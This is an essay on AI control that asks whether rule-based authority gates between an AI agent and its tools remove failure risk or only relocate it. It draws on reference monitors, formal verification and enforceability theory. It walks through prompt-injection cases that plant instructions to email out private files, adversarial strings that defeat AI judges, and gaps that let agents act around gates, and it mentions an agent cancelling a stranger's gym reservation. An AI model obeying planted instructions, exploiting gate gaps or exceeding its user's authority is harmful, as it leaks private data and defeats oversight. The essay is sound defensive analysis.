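# Do structural guarantees in AI control remove the risk of failure or only move it?

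## What an authority gate is and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "send this message to this address", which ordinary software then carries out. AI control is the branch of AI safety that tries to keep such a system from doing serious harm even when the model is mistaken, manipulated or working against its operators. One family of proposals puts a fixed, rule-based program between the model and its tools to block whatever the rules forbid. Supporters say this provides a guarantee, whereas training only makes good behavior likely. Well before AI agents existed, people who certify software for aircraft and nuclear reactors were asking whether such guarantees remove the risk of failure or only move it.

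A scientist asks an AI research assistant to summarise some papers and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant can read the scientist's files, read web pages and send email. An outsider has planted an instruction in one of the web pages, telling the assistant to email a private file to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, can succeed because the model receives the scientist's request and the outsider's page as one stream of text, and the outsider can imitate any marker in that stream that is supposed to identify a real instruction.

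The developer might train the model to ignore instructions that turn up in web pages, or have a second model read each outgoing email and judge whether it looks right. Both are learned safeguards, meaning that the protection depends on how a trained model behaves on whatever input it happens to get. An authority gate is a different sort of thing: a program outside the model, with no learned parts, that must approve each action before the action takes effect. For the research assistant, the simplest useful gate holds a list of addresses and allows an email only if every recipient is on it. The stranger isn't on the list, so the file stays where it is. The gate never reads the web page, and so nothing on the page can persuade it. (It never reads the email for sense either. A message to a listed colleague goes out whatever is in it.)

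Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe a fuller version of the design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They split each action into three steps. First, the model proposes an action by choosing a type from a finite menu and filling in the parameters. A checker then computes either "allow" or "deny" from the action, its parameters and the context (the user, the session and the labels on the data). If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter builds the tool call, which the model never writes itself. Their example is also a research assistant with email, but its rules go further than a list of addresses. For instance, the body of an email may not include material labelled confidential unless a separate, logged step has released it.

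### The reference monitor

The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel to work out how. The panel concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that the danger was a malicious user who was authorized to use the machine and could write programs for it. Keeping strangers out would not stop such a user, so the panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, device or other program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In the modern version, the AI model takes the place of the untrusted user's program.

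Anderson attached three requirements, each with a reason:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet all the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

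A Honeywell system of the time shows how the requirements depend on each other. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But for jobs such as input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. This broke the rule that the check must always be invoked. If the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, then, as Anderson pointed out, the mechanism ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

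The requirement of smallness matters most for the modern argument. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated smallness with being capable of proof. The panel had little faith in the alternative, which was to hire skilled people to try to break into the system. A successful attack reveals some flaws, but Anderson wrote that if the attackers fail, all anyone can say is that the system's security is unknown.

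### "Usually" and "never"

Bhattarai and Vu state the modern claim bluntly: "A system that usually follows policy is not secure." They argue that a 5 per cent attack success rate should reassure nobody, because a single success can leak a password or corrupt an experiment. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 50. The real risk may be higher, because attackers can learn from their failures. Better training lowers the success rate, but on this view no amount of training can reduce it to zero, because the defence is in the same stream of text that the attacker can write in.

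Bhattarai and Vu promise only authorization security, which means that the system carries out no action its policy forbids. They distinguish this from overall safety, which means that nothing harmful happens at all, and note that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. They call the gate one essential layer and recommend keeping the others. The paper reports no experiment but sets targets for future tests: no forbidden tool calls executed, fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions blocked by mistake, and a loss of less than 10 per cent in the agent's success at its tasks. The last two targets reflect the fact that a strict gate can make the agent less useful.

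Others have made much the same case. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends that designers focus more on deterministic safeguards, outside the language model, that limit what the system can do. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a commercial gate and promises a "non-bypassable" boundary that filters and monitoring cannot replace. The measured coverage was slightly short of complete. In normal running, Fatmi's test rig recorded 0.9993, which by the paper's definition means that about seven in 10,000 execution attempts led to an execution without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the rig introduced on purpose, and none of the listed bypass attempts succeeded. The rig may well account for the whole gap, but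 readers have to take Fatmi's word for it.

Xiang (2026), in *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, makes a more careful claim. Xiang says the architecture turns safety from a matter of probable behaviour into a "conditionally sound system property", and lists twelve assumptions on which this depends. Xiang reports no bypass in 10,000 adversarial trials. The system also has to catch the model drifting from the user's request to a goal of its own, and there the success rate of attacks fell from 41.2 per cent to 3.9 per cent, which is a big improvement but not a guarantee. The result is weaker because the drift check relies partly on a separate trained model that scores how closely an action matches the original request, so part of the "structural" system is a learned safeguard. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) acknowledges the general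 problem. Its design sends every side effect through deterministic checks, but some of those checks may depend on a classifier's output about, say, whether a document is sensitive, and the gate enforces that output even when it is wrong.

The list of email addresses is a good test case because it requires no such opinion, so the guarantee should hold there if it holds anywhere.

### The objection

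A deterministic gate always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, but that answer may be wrong. If the scientist's list still contains the address of someone who left the project last year, or the program that compares addresses has a bug, the gate will make the same mistake every time the case comes up. The objection is that the designer has only moved the uncertainty, from whether the model will behave to whether the gate is right.

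Bhattarai and Vu anticipate part of this. They admit that gates are hard to design and that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They argue that this difficulty favours gates, because a learned safeguard attempts the same impossible task by pattern-matching, while a gate only enforces policies that people have written down. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather rely on training alone, but it doesn't address the worry about the list. Enforcing a written policy perfectly is an achievement, but it is only as useful as the policy. Their central theorem also assumes that the gate is implemented correctly. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, many of these systems come with a formal specification (an exact statement of what the gate must allow and forbid), but none comes with a proof that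 its enforcement is correct.

Reliability engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes the international standard on functional safety, which defines a random hardware failure as one that happens at a random time and results from a process of degradation, as when a component wears out. Electropedia, the official electrotechnical vocabulary, ties a systematic failure "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove (*systematic failure*, 2014). Replacing a worn part with an identical new one therefore fixes a random failure, but reinstalling the same faulty program does not fix a systematic one. A note in the standard, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, adds that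 engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures.

Software doesn't wear out, so apart from the hardware beneath it, a gate can only fail systematically. We can still give its failure a probability. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that failure is certain once circumstances activate a fault, but those circumstances have a probability. Nearly any input will activate some faults, while others require a very unusual combination of circumstances. The gate with the out-of-date list might run for years without incident because the assistant never tries to write to the person who left.

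The same reasoning blurs the contrast between "probabilistic" training and "deterministic" gates. A trained model is also a program with fixed contents. Without the random element in how it picks its words, it too will, in principle, repeat its mistakes on identical input. Its blind spots are design faults in the sense of the Electropedia definition, and the 5 per cent in Bhattarai and Vu's argument would then be a frequency over some collection of attacks, much like Rushby's probability of meeting the wrong circumstances. A person can read a gate's list of forty addresses and page of code and hope to find every fault in them, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a language model. Being simple enough to check in this way is Anderson's third requirement, and it seems a better foundation for the claim than determinism.

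The word "probability" can also refer to different kinds of uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, illustrate this with a coin. Nobody can predict the next toss, even of a coin known to be fair, and no further study will help. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. Whether the coin is fair is a fixed fact that we don't know, and tossing it many times will reduce our ignorance. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. Uncertainty about whether a simple safety program is flawed is epistemic, since the program either contains a fault that matters or it doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby show how to read the probability as a frequency, by imagining all the programs that the same developers might have written for the same job and asking what share of them would be flawed.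 But the operator has installed only one of those programs, and it is already flawed or sound.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI judge misses 1 per cent of forbidden emails, independently each time, and the assistant proposes 10,000 of them. About 100 get through. Now suppose a gate replaces the judge, and a careful assessor who has looked at all the evidence thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the gate contains a fault. If the gate is sound, no forbidden emails get through. If it is faulty, and we pessimistically assume that every one of the 10,000 triggers the fault, they all get through. Given the assessor's uncertainty, the expected number is again 100. But the judge's operator can expect regular failures and measure their rate, while the gate's operator will most likely see none, with a small chance of a disaster. A long clean record is also weaker evidence of safety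 than it looks, because a sound gate and a gate whose fault has not yet been triggered produce the same record. The assessor can examine the list and the code more closely, and each check may lower the 1 per cent.

The first place to look for a fault is the rules. Rushby judged that building software to the wrong requirements was the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and an address list with the wrong people on it is a small example. Even if the rules are right, the fault may be in the code that applies them, or in the compiler, operating system or machine that the code runs on. Anderson's panel already assumed working hardware, reliable identification of users and locked doors. The trusted base is everything that has to work for the guarantee to hold and that nobody has proved correct. It can include a great deal of other people's software even when the gate has very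 few rules.

The remaining place is easy to miss when one examines only the gate. Most designers would keep the AI judge as well as the gate, hoping each will catch what the other lets through. But if the same person wrote the address list and the judge's instructions, a single wrong belief about who is on the project ends up in both. The two can then fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. This is why Littlewood and Rushby warn against multiplying failure rates. Two safety systems that each fail once in a thousand demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

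## What a gate guarantees and under which conditions

Suppose the scientist's assistant opens a PDF in which an outsider has hidden an instruction. It tells the assistant to email out the secret key file that the scientist uses to log in to other machines. Bhattarai and Vu trace nearly this case through their gate. The model follows the instruction and proposes a SendEmail action with the outsider as recipient, "summary" as the subject and the key as the body. SendEmail is on the list of action types, so the proposal is at least well formed.

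Next the checker computes its answer with a function called σ. The file containing the key is labeled "confidential", and the body of the email inherits that label. The policy requires a release step called Declassify, which has not taken place, so σ returns "deny". The adapter never runs, and the log records the refusal and the labels that led to it.

Their theorem extends this to any sequence of model outputs. If σ is "correctly implemented", no such sequence can cause an action that is off the menu or for which σ returns "deny".

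This is close to true by definition, because if every action has to pass σ and only approved actions go ahead, no denied action goes ahead. Bhattarai and Vu take "correctly implemented" to mean deterministic, free of language models and placed so as to check every action. The last of these is Anderson's old requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. The difficulty is in meeting this condition, which requires five pieces of software to work: the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the component that assigns and compares labels, the adapters and the log.

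The labels look hardest to get right. The model has read the key and then written the email itself, perhaps in other words, and nothing in the text shows where its contents came from. A strict gate can treat everything the model writes after opening a confidential file as confidential, but then it also blocks the legitimate summary that the scientist asked for. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this drawback and propose the Declassify step as the remedy, which returns the decision to whoever approves the release. They don't claim that the gate can sanitize arbitrary prose.

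### Could a learned filter promise as much?

Bhattarai and Vu offer a second theorem, which covers any system that gives the model trusted instructions and untrusted material in one stream of text and tells them apart only by their content and the model's own computation. For any such system, they say, an attacker could write some text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

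The support for this is a proof sketch of a few sentences. It describes a filter that judges by content as a rule of thumb applied to words the attacker chooses, and describes such rules as "forgeable by construction". But that is more or less what needs to be proved. A tighter argument is that if a filter looks only at content and accepts a certain sentence as a command from the scientist, it must also accept that sentence from the outsider. This holds only if the filter ignores the sentence's position in the stream, and a model could in principle learn to obey nothing after a certain point. Bhattarai and Vu reply that attackers can mimic or override such cues, which is a fair description of what has happened to past models but doesn't prove that it must happen to every possible model.

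Even if we accept the theorem, it shows only that a learned filter can fail. A language model that picks its words at random from a distribution gives almost any reply some probability above zero, so the theorem would be equally true of a filter that fails once in ten attacks and of one that fails once in ten trillion. Bhattarai and Vu say they don't claim that every deployment will fail or that learned defences never help. They give a reason why a learned filter can't offer the same kind of guarantee as a gate, but finding out which of the two lets more through requires measurement.

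*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a statistical guarantee for learned judges. The operator collects examples of known violations and sets the judge's threshold so that its miss rate (the share of violations it lets through) stays below δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a task. The chance that a task includes a violation is then at most δ, as long as the violations in real use resemble the examples, which an attacker tries to prevent. If changes to the text that the judge sees can raise its miss rate by up to η, the bound rises to δ + Hη. In a task of 20 steps, an η of 5 percentage points raises the bound to 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the risk.

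Ray scored 23 AI judges on 132 short instructions from a public benchmark, 35 of them attack goals. With δ at 5 per cent, the calibration set every judge to block everything, probably because the sample was small. Ray calibrated on half the attack goals at a time, or 17 or 18 goals, and the usual formula adds one imaginary miss for caution. One miss in 18 or 19 is more than 5 per cent, so even a perfect judge would have failed. The other result is harder to dismiss. Adding a fixed string of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges that Ray tested this way. The instructions lacked the context a deployed judge would see, so the exact figures may not carry over, but η can evidently be large.

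### A proof that covers every action the AI could take

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) try to prove that a gate is correct, which Bhattarai and Vu assume. They compare their approach to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when the power fails, so the rods work whatever has gone wrong in the rest of the plant. The software equivalent is the framework, the ordinary program that carries out the AI's chosen action.

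The framework is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that accepts a program only if it can prove the properties the programmer has stated. The AI is represented by a procedure with no contents that returns some value of type Action. The checker has no other information about that value, so the proof must hold for every value of that type, which programmers call "havoc". Nobody has to prove anything about the AI, because the proof covers the worst action it could choose at every step.

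The argument compares two descriptions of the framework: an abstract model, simple enough to reason about, and a detailed version of how the framework operates. Each moves in steps. In state *s* the AI picks an action *a* from the permitted set *A*. The system then emits an event *e* and ends in a new state *s′*. For an email gate, *e* might be "this message goes to this address" or, after a refusal, "nothing happens". The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that each step either satisfies or breaks, such as "if *e* is an email, its recipient is on the list". With M for the abstract model and I for the detailed implementation, the theorem has two assumptions:

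- (A1) For every infinite sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … from *A*, every step of the abstract model satisfies Π_M.
- (A2) The implementation *refines* the model. There is a relation R that pairs states of the model with states of the implementation, and a relation Q that does the same for events. The two starting states form a pair. Whenever two states form a pair and the implementation can take a step on action *a*, the model can take a step on the same *a*, and the resulting events and states again form pairs. If the model's step satisfies Π_M, the matching step satisfies Π_I.

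It follows that Π_I(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i* ≥ 0 of the implementation, whatever is choosing the actions.

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the implementation. The starting states form a pair, and by A2 each step has a counterpart in the model on the same action, so the entire run has a matching run in the model. A1 covers every sequence of actions in the model, so each step of the matching run satisfies Π_M, and by A2 the result also holds for the real run. The proof uses the model because it's much easier to prove something about every sequence of actions in the simple model than in the detailed one.

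Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines that passes control from one stage of an agent's work to the next. The interface has four action types, and the policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a set number of steps. Since writing such proofs by hand is slow, they had language models write the specifications and proofs and used Dafny to check them. They tested two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran each twice, once letting the models see the framework's code while writing the safety properties and once not. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the workflow, although in one of the four runs a safety condition was empty and so held trivially.

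That is a proof of concept on a very small system. Moon and Varshney say the engineering test will come with interfaces that have dozens of action types and more complicated logic. They also point out that the theorem covers the detailed model of the framework, not the Python program that runs. Dafny translates its code into Python, and they tested the result on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, but nobody has proved the translation correct.

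The trusted base, in their account, has these parts:

- the policy Π_I itself
- the relations R and Q, which fix what counts as a match between model and implementation
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a value of type Action
- the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the world

The list of conditions does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. This is an achievement because nobody knows how to verify them.

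Moon and Varshney name three ways in which a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might not go through, in which case Dafny refuses it and the designers find out before anyone relies on it. The other two, a policy that misses what its authors wanted and an effect that goes around the gate, set off no alarm in Dafny. (Faults in the compiler, or in the operating system and hardware, belong on the list too. The paper deals with them elsewhere.)

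*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a separate project, reached a machine-checked guarantee with a different proof tool, Rocq. Its conditions are much the same, in that the running system must match the formal model and there must be no hidden effects. The project compared the system with the model on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of instructions and found no disagreement. This is good evidence that they match, but it comes from testing rather than proof, so the guarantee for the running system depends partly on how good the tests are.

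### Effect exclusivity

Effect exclusivity is the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the gate. Let *X* be the set of all outside effects the agent can have and *E*_I the set of events in the verified implementation. Effect exclusivity holds if for every *x* in *X* there is an *e* in *E*_I that represents it. Moon and Varshney need this assumption to get from their theorem, which is about events in a formal description, to a corollary about the deployed system.

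The scientist's assistant reads web pages as well as sending email, and to read a page it has to send a request to somebody else's computer. A gate that checks only email recipients therefore doesn't control everything that leaves, and even a careful review of the address list wouldn't reveal the gap. Guaranteeing that the private file stays put also requires a rule about web requests.

Designers differ on how to make the assumption true. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a commercial gate that runs as a hook, a piece of code that the agent framework calls just before each tool call. The paper lists as a trust assumption that the framework calls the hook. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), who also write for a company with a product, consider this too weak in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. They think that an agent can reach a control that shares its process, and that a control the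 agent's side has to call depends on that side's cooperation. They put the check in a separate process on the only path to the action, and the agent won't start if the check isn't running. A background program also looks for actions that took effect without passing the expected checkpoints. This is sensible because it tests the assumption while the system is in use.

Another approach is to control who holds the credentials. *Proof of Execution* (2026) derives a complete record of the agent's actions from "effector-exclusive credentialing", meaning that only the component that carries out actions has the credentials to do so. An agent that finds another route to the mail server would have no credentials to use there. The paper's final bound also includes a named error term for each assumption about deployment, so anyone who quotes the bound must include the uncertainty about those assumptions.

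The most thorough method is to isolate the whole agent. In *Kairos* (2026), the model, its tools, its memory and any programs it starts all run inside an isolated environment, and every effect that leaves passes a monitor before it becomes irreversible. This holds regardless of the agent's behaviour, but only if the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine work correctly. Most of the best models, however, run on their developers' computers, so the agent has to send its whole conversation out over the network. *Kairos* counts this channel as internal, which is a deliberate exception to effect exclusivity, and assumes that the model's provider isn't working with the attacker. That assumption is reasonable for most users, and they could drop it by running the model inside the environment.

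### More capable models and wider interfaces

Safety training that works on today's models might fail on a more capable one. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken in this way, and they are right about the theorem. A more capable AI may choose a better sequence of actions for its purposes, but those actions still come from *A*, and the proof covers every sequence drawn from *A*. For example, if no action in *A* can send mail to a stranger, the AI can't send any, however well it plans.

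The gate's guarantee holds only if the running code matches its specification. Moon and Varshney say that this match is a property of ordinary software and doesn't decay as models improve. A better model doesn't add faults to the gate. But as Rushby explained, a fault does harm only when circumstances activate it, and a more capable model that is working against its operators could be better at finding those circumstances. How much this matters depends on how many faults there are and how much of the trusted base the agent can probe.

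The guarantee also depends on how much each action can do. PocketFlow's policy permits a tool call if the tool is on the list. If someone adds a shell, the standard tool for running typed commands, the theorem remains true and Dafny would accept the same proof, but a single permitted action can now delete files, start programs or open network connections. Moon and Varshney say that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is only as safe as the shell. Bhattarai and Vu rule out free-form execution from the start and call the restriction a feature.

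That seems a fair trade for a research assistant that only reads and sends email. But programming agents do much of their work through a shell, and the text of a shell command doesn't show what its effects will be. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three commands. The agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a gate should allow the first and block the second.

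Their system, from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network traffic. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into a sequence drawn from 11 types of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Labels travel with the data, so the overwritten report is now labelled sensitive. If the policy permits everything the command did, the system makes the changes real; otherwise it discards them. When a script reads one file and then writes another, the system assumes that data flowed between them, whether or not it did. In replays of recorded agent runs, it blocked all 344 attacks in which it could trace every action, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent).

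This recovers a narrow interface from a wide one, but it requires trusting much more software than a list of forty addresses does. Sistla and colleagues proved, with the proof checker Lean, that their policy preserves seven safety properties over abstract action sequences of any length. The proof does not cover the translation from recorded system calls to abstract actions. They tested that translation heavily and fixed gaps that an attacking AI had found, but it still has to be trusted, as do the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the layered file system, the network proxy and Lean itself. The figure of 344 also excludes attacks that used databases or background processes, which the system can only block entirely.

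### What any monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced by any gate, even a perfect one that sees everything. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers every mechanism that watches a program step by step and halts it when it is about to break a rule, including reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system enforcement. It shows that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, in computer science's narrow sense of the term. A safety property forbids something bad that, once it has happened, is visible in a finite stretch of the record and can't be undone by anything later.

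The monitor observes only the run in progress, so whether a run violates the policy must depend on that run alone. It can't observe future steps, so it must never allow a violation on the grounds that later steps might correct it. It has to act at a particular moment, so every run that violates the policy must do so within a finite number of steps.

Schneider's own example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is close to the scientist's problem. A monitor for this needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where no rule accepts a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. Access control, which forbids operations by anyone without permission, works the same way. Effect exclusivity is a condition here too. Schneider warned, a quarter of a century before AI agents, that the monitor matches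 the intended rule only if "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Information-flow policies are different because a monitor can't check them from a single run. For example, whether an email reveals anything about the private file depends on what the email would have said if the file had been different. The monitor can only enforce a stricter policy that implies the one we want, such as the ban on sending after reading, and must then block many harmless emails too. The labels in Bhattarai and Vu's gate, and in the system of Sistla and colleagues, are compromises of this kind.

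A monitor also can't make sure that something good eventually happens. It can stop a shop from doing anything else once a customer has paid, but it can't make the shop deliver. Adding a deadline doesn't make delivery enforceable. "Deliver within three days" is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" because it can refuse the login, even though it couldn't prevent the failure. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

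Ray updates the theory for agents whose actions, like a bank transfer, can't be undone. If the gate can look up a fixed set of yes-or-no facts and must never interfere with a run that complies with the policy, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its memory is enough to recognise an acceptable history. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on payments to each person, because it only needs a running total for each person and day. It can also enforce a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

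### Truth, and harm through permitted actions

Operators would very much like a rule against ever sending a false statement. This is a safety property by Schneider's definition, because the bad thing happens at the moment the false email leaves, but the gate can't tell whether a statement is false. Whether "the trial succeeded" is true depends on what happened in the laboratory, and neither the proposed action nor the gate's record of earlier actions contains that information. Ray's example is a more modest rule against emailing personal information to people outside an approved list. The gate can check the list, but someone or something has to read a paragraph to decide whether it contains personal information. If an AI judge does this, the rule is only as reliable as the judge. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for the same reason.

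Harm can also come from actions that break no rule. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 22 per cent on another require a judgement about content that no formal monitor could make. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the wider problem as a gap between safe actions and safe tasks. Most systems check actions one at a time or in short sequences, and the survey found none that reliably closes the gap at scale.

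How much harm gets through also depends on how much the rules permit. Uchibeke's company offered a $5,000 prize to people who could talk an agent into misbehaving. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6 per cent of the time. Under a restrictive one, a similar group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Although this is a company's test of its own product, and 879 failures can't rule out a success rate of a few in a thousand, the difference is large.

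A better rule would have prevented some failures. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) reports that an agent cancelled a gym reservation that did not belong to its user, using only access it legitimately held. Its permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. With a rule covering this, a gate could easily have checked that the reservation belonged to the agent's user.

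## Errors in the rules the gate enforces

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation did so because nobody had written a rule about whose reservations it could change. Rule-writers also make other kinds of mistakes, and the scientist's email assistant can illustrate four of them.

The simplest error is a rule that allows something it should block. The scientist wants the assistant to write only to members of the project, but whoever sets up the gate allows every address at the university. The gate then applies its rule correctly and lets through a message to a rival group at the university.

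A rule can also omit a case. For example, the assistant might be able to send calendar invitations as well as email. The invitations pass through the gate, so effect exclusivity holds. But the rule about recipients covers only email, so the gate would not stop an invitation with a private paragraph pasted into it.

Other rules forbid nothing because every action satisfies them. Suppose the policy bans sending any attachment labelled "confidential", but no program in the scientist's office applies that label. Every attachment then satisfies the rule. Logicians call this vacuous truth, as when "all the unicorns in this room are asleep" is true because the room has no unicorns. The flaw is easy to overlook because the rule reads like a sensible one.

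Finally, several permitted steps can together cause harm. The assistant may add people to the address list when they join the project, and it may email anyone on the list. Each permission is reasonable, but combined they let it email anyone.

Rules can also be too strict, but the scientist will find out within days, when a legitimate message fails to arrive. Nobody complains about a rule that permits too much until something goes wrong, so I expect those mistakes to last longer.

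### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case of harm through permitted steps. A company that rented out computer time gave its compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

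Every check in this story returned the correct result. The failure occurred because the compiler held authority from two parties, the operators and the user, and had no way to keep track of which authority it was using. An AI agent is in much the same position when it reads a web page while holding its user's permissions. Hardy's remedy was to bundle each permission with the request it belongs to, so that the compiler would write the user's output with the user's permission and the statistics with its own. That is harder for a language model, which mixes the words of the scientist and the outsider before it proposes anything. A gate can still apply the idea coarsely, for example by blocking changes to the address list once the assistant has read an outside page.

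In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman answered the question of whether a designer can check in advance that no sequence of permitted steps leads to a forbidden one. They started from a table of permissions like Anderson's and allowed programs to change it through fixed commands. A command tests whether certain permissions are present and, if so, adds or deletes permissions or creates or removes users and files. In this model, the designer has to check whether any sequence of commands can put a given permission into a cell that lacked it.

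They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every set of commands. The proof constructs commands that imitate an arbitrary computer program, using the growing table as its memory, and that leak the permission exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that always answered correctly could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

This result has little bearing on small policies, because its proof needs a table that can grow without limit. If the commands can't create users or files, a table with *u* users, *f* files and *k* kinds of permission has at most 2^(*ufk*) states. With two users, five files and two kinds of permission, that is 2²⁰, or about a million, and a laptop can check them all. Larger tables may take impractically long, because nobody knows a fast general method even for this restricted problem. Some particular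 cases can still be settled even though no method settles every case, and the scientist's is easy if the address list never changes.

Actions that alter permissions need care. If the assistant can't edit the list, or if the scientist has to confirm each new name, the assistant can no longer add someone on its own and then email them. Even an analysis that found no problem would cover only permissions. The assistant could send a file to a permitted colleague who then shares it publicly, and the permissions table would stay the same.

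### How PocketFlow's safety condition became empty

In one of Moon and Varshney's four PocketFlow runs, the safety condition was empty, so it was true for the same reason as the sentence about unicorns. They describe the case in enough detail to follow step by step.

The models that wrote the specification filled in a template with fields for the files the agent has read, the tools it has called and the number of steps it has taken. The safety condition has one part for each field, and each part applies one of PocketFlow's three limits.

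The sensitive act in the document-retrieval workflow is opening a document. The program checks this act against a list of allowed documents and then records it in a field called "docs_read". The template has no field for documents.

In the run where the model could not see the code, it had to express everything in the template's vocabulary, so it treated opening a document as a kind of tool call and recorded it in the field for tools. The condition "every tool called is on the allowed list" then meant that every document opened was on the allowed list, which is the rule one would want.

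The run that went wrong was the one in which the model could read the code. The model noticed, correctly, that documents are not tools and that the template had nowhere to put them. So it left the field for tools unchanged at every step, with a comment that this workflow had no tool list to enforce. The field therefore stayed empty in every state the system could reach. Every tool in an empty list is an allowed tool, and Dafny accepted the proof. (The same listing leaves the record of files unchanged too, since the workflow reads no files. That seems to leave the limit on steps as the only part with anything to restrict.)

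The specification had to pass three quality checks before the final proof, and it passed them all:

- *Resolution.* Dafny must be able to read the specification and find its types consistent within 30 seconds.
- *Vacuity.* A tool strips the proof's main supporting assumption down to almost nothing and deletes the reasoning. What remains must fail, because a specification that accepts an empty proof demands nothing.
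- *Discrimination.* A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and the altered version must also fail.

Neither the vacuity check nor the discrimination check caught the problem. Both alter only the file that contains the proof, and they test whether the proof as a whole is trivial. It was not, because it still had to show that the detailed system matched the simple model. The checks did not separately test whether each part of the safety condition applied to anything.

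The program still had its own list, which may have kept it from opening any forbidden documents. But the proof no longer covered that list, yet Dafny's verdict looked the same as in the other runs.

The barrier between the model and the code was meant to prevent a different error, in which a model writes a "rule" that merely redescribes what the program already does. It helped here largely by accident, because a model with less information had to use the field it was given. There was only one such workflow, with one run per condition, so we can't tell how often either outcome would recur. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every part of the safety condition has something to apply to in some reachable state, but they list this check as still needed.

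### Errors in specifications written by experts

People wrote checks that could never fail long before language models did. For *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year re-examining a C library at Amazon Web Services that came with 169 small machine-checked proofs. They found no new bugs in the code but several in the specifications. One check would run only when a number *a* was both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5, which is impossible, so it never ran and never failed. Amazon's engineers had used a coverage tool, which reports the lines of code that a check reaches, but it had missed this error, possibly for years. Priya and colleagues found it with a tool that tests whether each check can be reached.

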